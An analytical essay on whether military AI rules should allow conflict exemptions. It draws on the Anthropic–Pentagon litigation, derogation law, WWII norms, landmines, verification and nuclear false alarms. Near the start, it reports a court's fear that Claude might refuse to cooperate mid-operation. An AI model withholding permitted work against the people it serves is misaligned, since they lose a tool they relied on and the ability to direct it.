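Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final terms, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On 27 August, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down one designation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might cause deaths by refusing to cooperate during an operation, and held that the law did not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought it did. The National Law Review's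 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the second designation remains in force for defence contractors despite the California ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

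Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons were wise. But if the Washington ruling stands, companies will be less able to set norms for military AI, because a supplier that insists on its own exceptions risks losing its defence business. The limits would then have to come from Congress, the Pentagon or a treaty.

### Derogation in human rights law

Michael complains that nobody can foresee every emergency. Human rights law has the same problem and deals with it by derogation, which lets a government suspend some of its obligations in an emergency. The main models are Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966. Both set conditions that a government must meet in any emergency, rather than listing scenarios.

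The emergency must threaten the life of the nation. The Covenant also requires the government to proclaim it officially. Both treaties require the government to tell the other parties, through an international official, which duties it has suspended and why, and to report when the suspension ends. It may suspend a duty only as far as the situation strictly requires. Neither treaty sets a limit in days, but the suspension must end with the emergency. The government may not suspend some protections, including the bans on torture and slavery.

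Courts have tested these conditions separately. Army officers who seized power in Greece in 1967 claimed an emergency and suspended many rights. The European Commission of Human Rights concluded in 1969 that no emergency had threatened the life of the nation. Britain claimed an emergency after the September 2001 attacks so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its highest court accepted in 2004 that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions, partly because British suspects who were just as dangerous remained free. Under a conflict exemption, the court could have asked only whether the emergency existed, and the British government would have won.

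The conditions do less to limit how long an emergency lasts. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament kept extending it for almost two years.

IHL has no general derogation clause because it was written for emergencies. Anyone who wants such a clause in a rule on military AI must explain why that rule needs one. The best explanation is that a duty to have a person approve every attack is stricter than existing law and makes no allowance for necessity. A state that suspended that duty would still have all its existing obligations to civilians.

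### A sample clause

A treaty with such a duty might contain the following clause. The periods of 24 and 72 hours are arbitrary.

1. A party that has suffered an armed attack threatening the life of the nation may suspend the duty to have a person approve each attack.
2. It may do so only for named weapons in a named area, and only where waiting for approval would probably cause grave loss of life.
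3. The head of government, or a lawful successor, must decide this personally after the attack has occurred. No party may arrange for a suspension to begin automatically.
4. The party must notify the other parties within 24 hours and give its reasons. It must keep the records that led to the decision.
5. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless the head of government renews it. Every weapon it covers must then stop attacking, even if it has lost contact with its operators.
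6. No party may suspend the duty to have a person decide on the use of nuclear weapons, or any rule of international humanitarian law.

A separate task exemption would cover interceptors, so governments could shoot down missiles without suspending the rules. The clause can therefore require that an attack has already happened. If a warning were enough, a government could respond to a false alarm by releasing drones against a country that had not fired. The drawback is that drones would need human approval to attack launch crews before the first warheads landed.

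The table applies the clause to an invented missile attack with a flight time of 25 minutes.

| Time | What happens | What the clause does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Satellites detect several hundred missiles. | Nothing yet. Interceptors may fire under their own task exemption. |
| 4 minutes | The warning reaches the head of government. | It allows no suspension. A person must still decide whether to order a nuclear reply. |
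| 25 minutes | Warheads destroy airfields and part of the capital. | The head of government, if alive and in contact, may release named drones against named launch sites. |
| 40 minutes | The drones lose their radio links. | They may continue inside the named area until the suspension expires. |
| 24 hours | The notice is due. | The government must explain itself, if it can still reach the other parties. |
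| 72 hours | Nobody has renewed the suspension. | The drones must stop by themselves. |

Only the clause's prohibitions have any effect in the first 25 minutes, when leaders make the most dangerous decisions. They need no signature or notice, and engineers can build some of them, such as the 72-hour cut-off, into the weapons beforehand. The notice comes too late to prevent anything, and whether anyone would examine the records depends on who survives. Because time is so short, a government might also prepare the order in peacetime and leave the leader only a button to press. That would satisfy the clause on a literal reading, although the leader would have had no time to consider whether the drones were necessary.

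The clause fits a long conventional invasion much better. A government that is losing ground over several months has time to name the weapons and the area, other states can challenge its reasons, and its own courts may hear a case while the war continues, though they may be reluctant to. In April, during the war with Iran, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, partly because it did not want judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If its judges were similarly reluctant, a government at war could renew its suspension every three days for years.

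## Whether rules of war have held when survival was at stake

The 72-hour limit in the sample clause would be useless if a government fighting for survival ignored it. Stanley Baldwin expected governments to do that, and the credibility argument for an exemption depends on his being right. Other wars have tested his prediction, though no general nuclear war has. In the 1930s most governments considered three ways of fighting barbaric: poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany had promised to limit all three. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a more recent test. Since 2022, Russia's neighbours have had to decide whether they can safely keep it.

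### Gas

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states promised not to use poison gas in war, though many reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. Britain and Germany repeated the promise to each other in 1939, but both still prepared for gas warfare.

The promise held on the battlefields of Europe, although both sides had pretexts for breaking it. Legro (1994) describes several in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. In September 1939, mustard gas killed and injured German soldiers at a bridge that Polish troops were defending. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The raid and the gas killed some 1,000 civilians as well as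 soldiers. The Allies did not use the disaster as an excuse to retaliate, and at first they covered it up.

The hardest test came in Germany's last weeks, when the regime faced certain destruction and still had chemical weapons. It used scarce transport to move them out of the way, so that no accident would give the Allies a pretext for using their own. The historian Frederic Brown has suggested that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, the rule against chemical weapons held because officers disobeyed, which an automatic system would not do.

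Germany was murdering millions of people with gas in its death camps, so moral horror of gas cannot have been the main reason for its restraint on the battlefield. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China, where the defenders could not retaliate with gas, and hardly ever against American or British troops. Britain might have broken its promise if Germany had invaded. In June 1940 Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed using mustard gas on German troops as they landed, even if Germany had not used gas first, and Churchill liked the idea.

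### Submarines

The London Protocol of 1936 confirmed rules that the main naval powers had accepted in 1930. They barred submarines from sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first making sure the people on board were safe. To obey, a submarine usually had to surface, which exposed it to attack by aircraft and other ships.

Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules at first, because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with the United States. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British liner Athenia, killing 112 people. Its captain, Lemp, claimed that he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser. Legro doubts that this was simple confusion, because the evening was clear and Lemp came close enough to see the lifeboats. He blames Lemp's training. The submarine service had taught its crews to be aggressive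 and never to miss a chance, but not to tell one kind of ship from another, and it had to explain the rules to them on the eve of war. By October, Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

British submarines behaved differently at first. In December 1939 the Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away and could easily have torpedoed it. Instead, the captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft chased him off. He reported that he considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had specifically stressed. By the spring of 1940, however, Britain too was attacking merchant ships without restriction.

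The United States dropped the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning on its first day at war. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. Joel Holwitt argues in *"Execute against Japan"* (2009) that naval leaders had prepared for this decision before the attack and knew that it would break the law. American submarines went on to sink more than a thousand merchant ships. The military case was strong, because the attack had badly damaged the Pacific Fleet and Japan depended on imports by sea. But nobody in Washington could seriously claim that the country's survival depended on sinking freighters without warning.

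### Bombing

No treaty specifically protected cities from air attack. Britain and Germany had only agreed to avoid bombing civilians and undefended cities, and each made its restraint conditional on the other's. The agreement wore away over about a year:

1. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. Historians still dispute whether these were defended cities and therefore permissible targets.
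2. On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. Four days later the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Hitler reportedly put the first raids down to somebody losing his head, and he did not retaliate.
3. On 24 August, twelve German bombers overshot their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about a hundred bombers set out for Berlin.
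4. In September, Germany began its mass raids on London.

In February 1942 Britain went further and made the morale of German civilians the main object of its bombing. RAND, an American research institute, later sponsored a history of this gradual escalation to look for causes that might recur in a future war.

Britain was in danger in 1940, so the case fits Baldwin's prediction well, and Walzer used it as his model of a supreme emergency. The danger explains less well why Churchill bombed Berlin when he did. According to one theory, he wanted to draw German attacks away from a British fighter force close to collapse. Legro replies that there is little direct evidence for this and that the fighter force was in much less trouble on 24 August than it would be two weeks later. Churchill had also already asked in July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date.

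### Military doctrine or fear of retaliation

The submarine rule was the most detailed of the three and broke down within weeks, while the much simpler promise about gas lasted the whole war, so careful drafting evidently wasn't enough to make a rule hold. *Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) addresses the wider debate between scholars who expect international norms to change what states do and those who think norms have little influence.

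In the 1994 study, he argues that whether a rule holds depends heavily on an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight, which he calls organisational culture. German submarine officers believed in attacking trade, while the British navy believed in battleships and saw the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. The Royal Air Force believed that bombing could break a nation's will, and its long-serving chief, Hugh Trenchard, rated the effect of bombing on morale at twenty times its physical effect. The German air force mainly supported the army, which helps explain why it dismissed the raids of May 1940. Neither side's generals liked gas. It slowed the fast advances that German officers wanted, and British airmen did not want to carry it in place of explosives they trusted.

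Legro tests this explanation on seven outcomes, among them the sinking of the Athenia and the Salmon's restraint. He compares it with three others: that accidents in war are random, that fear of a surprise attack makes each side strike first, and that armed forces with similar structures behave alike. He finds that organisational culture predicts all seven outcomes and that no rival predicts more than three. This is impressive, but all seven come from two countries in one war, and Legro did the scoring himself. It is also easy to infer a service's beliefs from what it later did. A reviewer of *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro's book on the same cases, noted that the origins of military preferences remain an open question.

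Legro did not include fear of retaliation, the obvious alternative explanation for restraint in using gas, among the rival theories because he was studying how accidents escalate and so compared theories of accidents. Japan's use of gas in China and Italy's in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 are good evidence that fear matters, because neither victim could answer in kind. Churchill also threatened retaliation, promising Stalin in 1942 that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops. But fear did not prevent the bombing of cities, even though both air forces could hit back. It also does little to explain why Germany did not use gas in April 1945, when it had almost nothing left for the Allies to destroy. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald conclude that deterrence alone does not explain why states have held back from using chemical and nuclear weapons, and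 that norms must be part of the explanation.

The American use of submarines fits poorly with Legro's argument about military culture. By his own account, the US Navy had ignored the submarine despite its potential value against Japan, so its culture should have favoured restraint. He could answer that his study is about accidental escalation, and that Stark's order to wage unrestricted submarine warfare was deliberate. Even so, a navy can evidently change its policy quickly when a weapon becomes useful.

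The two explanations are compatible, because a threat to retaliate works best on an army that does not much want the forbidden weapon. If that is right, a rule that a person must approve each drone attack is less likely to hold, since armed forces want autonomous drones and have started to build tactics around them. A rule on nuclear launch has better prospects, because few leaders or generals want a machine to make that decision for them.

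### Mines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the closest precedent for a military AI norm without a conflict exemption. It bans making, storing, transferring and using mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes near, and its parties promised to obey it "under any circumstances". According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the negotiators rejected a proposal to allow mines temporarily in conflicts with an enemy outside the treaty. A party may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. Russia never joined, and neither did the United States, which wanted to keep the option of using mines in Korea.

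Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. No other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members. All five states blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that Poland cited its need for a "credible defense posture" and that Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime.

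Ukraine was already at war, so it could not simply leave the Mine Ban Treaty. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty because, it said, circumstances had fundamentally changed since it joined. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) rejects this, arguing that the provision Ukraine relied on, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, does not apply to armed conflict. Several other parties objected, and Responsible Statecraft reads the same convention to mean that their objections should have stopped the suspension from taking effect. The United Nations left the parties to settle the matter. In December 2025 they concluded that the treaty does not permit suspension, even during armed conflict, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*.

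The decision left the rule formally intact, but Ukrainian soldiers probably kept laying mines. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (June 2026) cited several sources, including Ukrainian units' social media, which suggest that Ukraine makes and uses them. The scale is unclear. If this is confirmed, it would be a clear violation by a state that the other parties still count as a member.

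The five states that left the treaty would probably have left even with a wartime exception, although supporters of exemptions could argue that one would have kept all six in. The five were at peace and wanted to have mines ready before a war began. An exception would have helped them only if it also let them make and store mines in peacetime, which would have left little of the treaty. The same problem would arise with autonomous drones, because a government can't design and test them in the 25 minutes of a missile's flight. Ukraine is a better example for supporters, since an exception might have made its conduct lawful, though it would not have protected anyone from the mines.

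If the credibility argument is right, breaking one rule will also weaken the others. The five states that left the mine ban treaty stressed their commitment to humanitarian law, but this is only weak evidence against the argument, since such statements are easy to make. Campaigners worry more about Ukraine's example, because if one government can "pause" a treaty when it is attacked, others may try the same with treaties unrelated to mines.

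### What four non-nuclear cases can show

The cases do not show states breaking the rules of war when their survival was at stake and keeping them otherwise, as we would expect if extreme danger were what caused violations.

| Case | Was the state's survival at stake? | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, Germany in 1945 | Yes, for the regime | It held on the battlefield. |
| Gas, Japan in China | No | Japan broke it repeatedly. |
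| Submarines, United States in 1941 | No | The navy dropped it within hours. |
| Bombing, Britain in 1940 | Yes | It broke down in stages. |
| Mines, Ukraine since 2024 | Yes | Ukraine probably broke it. |
| Mines, the five states that left | They feared it would be | They withdrew before any war. |

Baldwin's prediction therefore describes Britain and Ukraine fairly well, but it is false as a general law. In the expected-harm formula, the compliance term k seems to depend as much on the weapon as on the danger, but six entries from four cases are too few to estimate its value.

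The main reason for caution about applying these cases to nuclear war is that leaders would have far less time to decide. Restraint worked in 1939 and 1940 partly because the combatants could wait and see. The German army had days to decide that the gas in Poland was a local blunder, and Hitler could ignore the first British raids because they did little damage. Leaders who think several hundred warheads are on the way have minutes, and if they wait and the attack is real, they could lose the ability to respond at all.

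A ban on gas is also simpler than most rules on AI. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* that enemies can agree on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when. A rule that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon is almost as simple as "no gas", but a rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much more like "some gas".

### How states could enforce a rule

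There are five main ways to make a state keep a rule on military AI, and most of them stop working once a nuclear war begins.

| Means | Before a nuclear war | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation in kind | Can deter a state that would lose from a free-for-all | Adds little to the destruction | None |
| Inspection | Possible, if states allow it | None | Possible, if records survive |
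| Domestic law | Can block money and deployment | Only through officers who refuse unlawful orders | Depends on surviving courts |
| Prosecution | A weak deterrent | None | Depends on who wins and what survives |
| Limits in equipment and training | Must be in place by now | Work without outside help | Can help forces stop fighting |

The threat of retaliation in kind works less well as a deterrent for military AI than for gas. A government with much better drones than its enemy may gain if both sides let their drones operate without human control, so the threat won't deter it. For nuclear launch, the threat is self-defeating, because a state that answered a rival's automatic launch system by building its own would create a second machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake.

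Domestic law works best years before a conflict, when a legislature can refuse to pay for a weapon or demand proof that it works. It can also affect decisions during one. General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that if the president gave him an illegal order, he would say so and propose legal options. That conversation might take a minute or two, and it can happen only if the order passes through a person.

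Prosecution failed even after the Second World War, when the victors still had working courts. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the London Protocol. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain had also ordered attacks without warning and the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed that his submarines had made such attacks from the day the United States entered the war. The tribunal in Tokyo convicted nobody for using gas in China. After a nuclear war in which both sides had released their drones, each could argue in its defence that the other had done the same. The threat of trial could also influence an officer only if he expected to survive, lose and face a court.

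Limits built into equipment have the advantage that nobody has to enforce them during the fighting. Many American nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents them from being armed without the right code. Engineers could design a drone whose weapon similarly stays locked until a person sends a coded approval for one particular attack. The lock stops a rogue officer or a software fault from firing the weapon, but not a government that holds the codes or has secretly ordered a second version of the software for wartime.

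Training is less visible, but the submarine cases suggest that it matters a great deal. Lemp received the rules late, after years of preparation for attacking trade, while the Salmon's captain had no such preparation to overcome. If drone crews practise asking for approval in peacetime exercises but switch off the approval requirement in every exercise that simulates a major war, their government has in effect taught them that the requirement doesn't apply in a major war. Legro recommends that civilian experts authorised by the highest levels of government review operational plans, because politicians often discover too late what their forces have prepared to do. This could work for AI if the reviewers can also see the software settings.

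### Why human control is hard to verify

Retaliation, inspection and prosecution all depend on someone finding out that a state has broken the rule. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) name verifiability as one of three conditions that help a norm take hold in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, along with states' willingness to adopt the norm and the possibility of enforcing it. The gas rule had no inspectors, but violations were still fairly easy to verify because gas left soldiers with burns.

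A missing human decision leaves much less evidence than new missile silos do. Suppose a drone over an enemy garrison sends an officer a picture of a soldier and waits for approval. Its software is set to hold fire if no answer arrives within ten seconds. A technician can change that setting to "attack" without altering the drone's appearance, route or explosive, and can change it back before an inspector arrives. By contrast, a state adding a hundred missile silos has to dig them, and satellites will photograph the holes.

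Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks during its missions. Inspectors therefore learn little from a label such as "human-in-the-loop". The researchers propose stricter oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function and helps to decide on lethal force, even if it only gives advice. Inspectors would then cover targeting software as well as drones, but they still would not know whether an officer who approved forty targets in a minute had looked at any of them.

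Another problem with NC3 is that states keep most of it secret, for good reasons. Showing a rival how warning software weighs radar and satellite data would also show the rival how to fool it, and a full plan of the launch network would give the rival a list of targets. Each government therefore has to take the others' promises of human control largely on trust, and resolution 80/23 asks only for policies and voluntary information.

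### Proposals for checking it

Sweijs and Romansky see two general ways to verify rules on military AI: examining the technical characteristics of the systems, or monitoring them in use. They do not think secrecy makes verification impossible. Norway and Britain have practised verifying the dismantlement of a mock nuclear weapon, using equipment that let inspectors confirm particular facts without learning the weapon's design. Software is harder to verify, because an inspector has to know that the program he examined is the one the weapon will later run.

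Engineers can partly solve this problem with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from every bit of a program. Almost any change to the program changes the hash. An inspector could record the hash of an approved version and compare it with the hash of the drone's software on a later visit. A match would show that the drone was running the approved version at that moment, provided the inspector could trust the hardware reporting the hash. Someone could still load another version the next day.

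Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), consider limits on features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's physical characteristics. A treaty could, for example, ban small drones that carry both an explosive warhead and a processor powerful enough to recognise people. Investigators could check compliance by examining battlefield wreckage, without entering military bases. But such a treaty would also ban drones that use the processor to help an officer choose targets more carefully, which armed forces would resist.

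The most detailed proposal is an older one, from Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They suggested that states record each attack, including what the operator saw and did. The state would keep the recording secret but give its hash to a treaty organisation. If somebody later accused the state of letting a machine choose a target, the state could show the organisation that one recording, and the organisation could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it since the hash was submitted.

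A scheme of this kind could show that a person pressed a button after seeing a particular picture for a set number of seconds. No published pledge can show that much. Investigators could test the scheme by asking for the recording of an attack they already knew about from wreckage or video, but it could not easily reveal attacks that the state had never recorded. A state could also stage the human step by having an officer approve whatever appeared. Investigators would probably notice if hundreds of known attacks in a long conventional war had no recordings, but a nuclear war might destroy the recordings and kill the people who wanted to see them.

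The records that matter for nuclear launch are therefore those from peacetime. A government could cover its sensitive equipment and invite foreign officers to watch an exercise in which the launch order passes from person to person. The officers could see where people make decisions, how long they have and what happens if one of them refuses. But they could not rule out a separate automatic way to launch that the government had switched off for the exercise.

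## Whether an exemption could be kept to the wars it was written for

If nuclear war were exempt, other governments would also have to verify whether a war qualified for the exemption. Supporters think careful drafters could limit the exemption to the few wars they had in mind.

### Four possible triggers

Every conflict exemption needs a trigger, the event that puts it into effect. The obvious candidates are a nuclear explosion, a confirmed missile launch, a threat to the state's survival and a declaration by its leader. To compare them, suppose a nuclear-armed state is losing a conventional war. Enemy tanks are 80 kilometres from its capital, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon. The state's generals want to release drones that attack any soldier they detect.

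| Trigger | Who decides | How soon | What the losing state could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Anyone with the right sensors, in many countries | Minutes after the explosion | Nothing, unless it explodes a weapon itself |
| Confirmed launch | The officers who run its warning system | A minute after launch, or much later if radar has to agree | That enemy ballistic missiles are in the air, which may be true every night |
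| Threat to survival | Its own government | Whenever the government chooses | That it may not survive, as soon as it starts to lose |
| Leader's declaration | Its leader | At once | Anything |

A nuclear explosion is the hardest of these events to fake, because seismic stations and satellites in several countries would detect it and other governments could check the claim themselves. A losing state could still exploit a loosely worded clause by exploding one of its own weapons, perhaps over the sea as a warning. The clause should therefore require that the weapon be another state's. It should also set the number of explosions that counts as a general nuclear war. Otherwise, a single warhead that sank one ship would exempt every drone on every front from the rules.

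Sensors that confirm a launch cannot detect what the missile is carrying. In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not. If a confirmed launch triggered the exemption, a state under such attacks could truthfully invoke it in a conventional war. Even a training exercise can look like an attack for a few minutes. One evening in March 1980, American sensors tracked Soviet missiles launched near the Kuril Islands, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers held an emergency conference and ended it five minutes later, when they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

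A threat to the state's survival is the trigger that best fits the moral case for an exemption, and it resembles the World Court's phrase about extreme self-defence. But it is very easy to stretch. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Russia lowered the threshold to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and it didn't need anyone else's consent to do so. Russia claims four partly occupied Ukrainian regions as its own territory, so it could describe a Ukrainian advance there as such a threat.

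A leader's declaration makes it clear whether the exemption is in force, but it does not limit which wars qualify. The leader of a losing state could immediately sign one and waive the rules for the entire war.

Drafters could let a leader declare the exemption only after another state's nuclear weapons had exploded on the country's territory. A state could not then invoke it just because it was losing a war. But the exemption would take effect too late for most of the uses its supporters have in mind, and any earlier trigger would have to rely on a warning of attack.

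### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warnings of attack are sometimes wrong. Around 1980, duty officers at four American command posts held a conference whenever a signal from a satellite or radar needed explaining. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, records 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or nearly two a week. Four times, officers went further and called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. The causes were a spent rocket falling out of orbit, Soviet launches in March 1980 and two computer failures. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

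The first computer failure came on 9 November 1979, when screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), output from software simulating such an attack in a test had somehow reached the live displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. NORAD, the command that runs the warning system, needed eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for staff to doubt the warning from the start, and that radars detected nothing.

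A chip worth less than fifty cents caused the next failure. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of attacking missiles as zero. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree on some details.

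| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command, which runs the bombers, sees 2 submarine-launched missiles on its screen, and 18 seconds later 200. |
| 2:27 | Its duty officer orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
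| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference. Soon afterwards a screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed. |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The airborne command post for the Pacific takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally rules out an attack. |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Podvig is less reassured, because officers who could see the raw sensor data still followed their checklists for half an hour. He also asks what they would have done if the display had come from a sophisticated AI system instead of a chip inserting random twos. A false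 but coherent assessment would be harder to dismiss than numbers with no pattern.

The record is compatible with both readings, but the senators' reassuring one depends on the officers having had little freedom to act. Crews could switch off engines they had started, but if the first screen had been enough to trigger an exemption at 2:25, drones could have attacked soldiers for half an hour before NORAD's formal denial. Even the strictest trigger could have failed, because a government that relied on a computer display to detect explosions could have seen that 220 missiles had "already landed" and believed that the war had begun.

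Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, yet the alert lasted 17 minutes, according to a memo by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, held by the National Security Archive. The officers' conference had ended after four minutes. An exemption might likewise stay in force after the reason for it had gone.

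During one of these alarms, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when his assistant told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. The time of the call fits June better, but the memoir that tells the story attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November.

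The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty near Moscow when new satellites reported one American missile and then four more. A siren sounded and a large red screen flashed "launch". Such alerts can make operators defer to machines even more, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019). Petrov judged the alarm false. According to RFE/RL, he thought it odd that the United States would attack with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radars still had not detected any missiles minutes later. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket motors.

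Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they say he prevented a nuclear war. Several higher command posts would still have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans seem to have called for waiting to retaliate until warheads exploded. But his judgement mattered, because nobody knew that night how his superiors would react if he confirmed the alarm. If the satellites' report alone had been enough to trigger an exemption, his doubts would have come too late to keep other weapons under human control.

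### How often an alarm would be real

Most alarms are false even with good sensors, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a state has 0.05 serious false alarms a year, or one every 20 years, and suffers 0.002 real attacks a year, or one every 500 years. Suppose also that its sensors detect every attack. These figures are invented. The chance that any given alarm is real is then:

0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.05) ≈ 0.038, or about 3.8 percent

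Over a thousand years, the state would expect 50 false alarms and 2 attacks. An exemption that took effect at every alarm would do so 52 times, 50 of them when no war had begun.

The usual remedy is to wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm the alarm. If it confirmed every real attack and only one false alarm in a hundred, an average of 0.5 of the 50 false alarms would pass the check, and 80 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. This assumes that the two sensors fail independently. The errors in 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers and communications equipment that handled data after it left the sensors, and a fault there could corrupt the data from both. If a shared fault caused one in five of the false alarms, all ten of those would pass the check, along with an average of 0.4 of the other 40.

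| What opens the exemption | False openings per 1,000 years | Real attacks per 1,000 years | Chance that an opening is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 50 | 2 | 3.8% |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |
| Two sensors, with a shared fault behind one false alarm in five | 10.4 | 2 | 16% |

Confirming a missile attack takes time. American satellites detect a launch after about a minute, according to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Radars can't detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon. In the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, the main radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, which take about 30 minutes to arrive. Radars have improved, but the earth's curvature still limits how early they can detect a missile, so a government that waited for radar confirmation might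 lose nearly half the flight time. Missiles from a submarine near the coast arrive much sooner. The early systems gave only three to seven minutes' warning of them, so confirmation might not come until the warheads were arriving.

A strict test can also miss a real attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the timing of any warning as a balance between false alerts and missed ones. If an enemy had destroyed the second sensor, the exemption would not apply in the war it was written for. Officers can still approve attacks one by one when an exemption wrongly fails to apply, but if it applies by mistake, machines may kill people in a country that has not attacked anyone.

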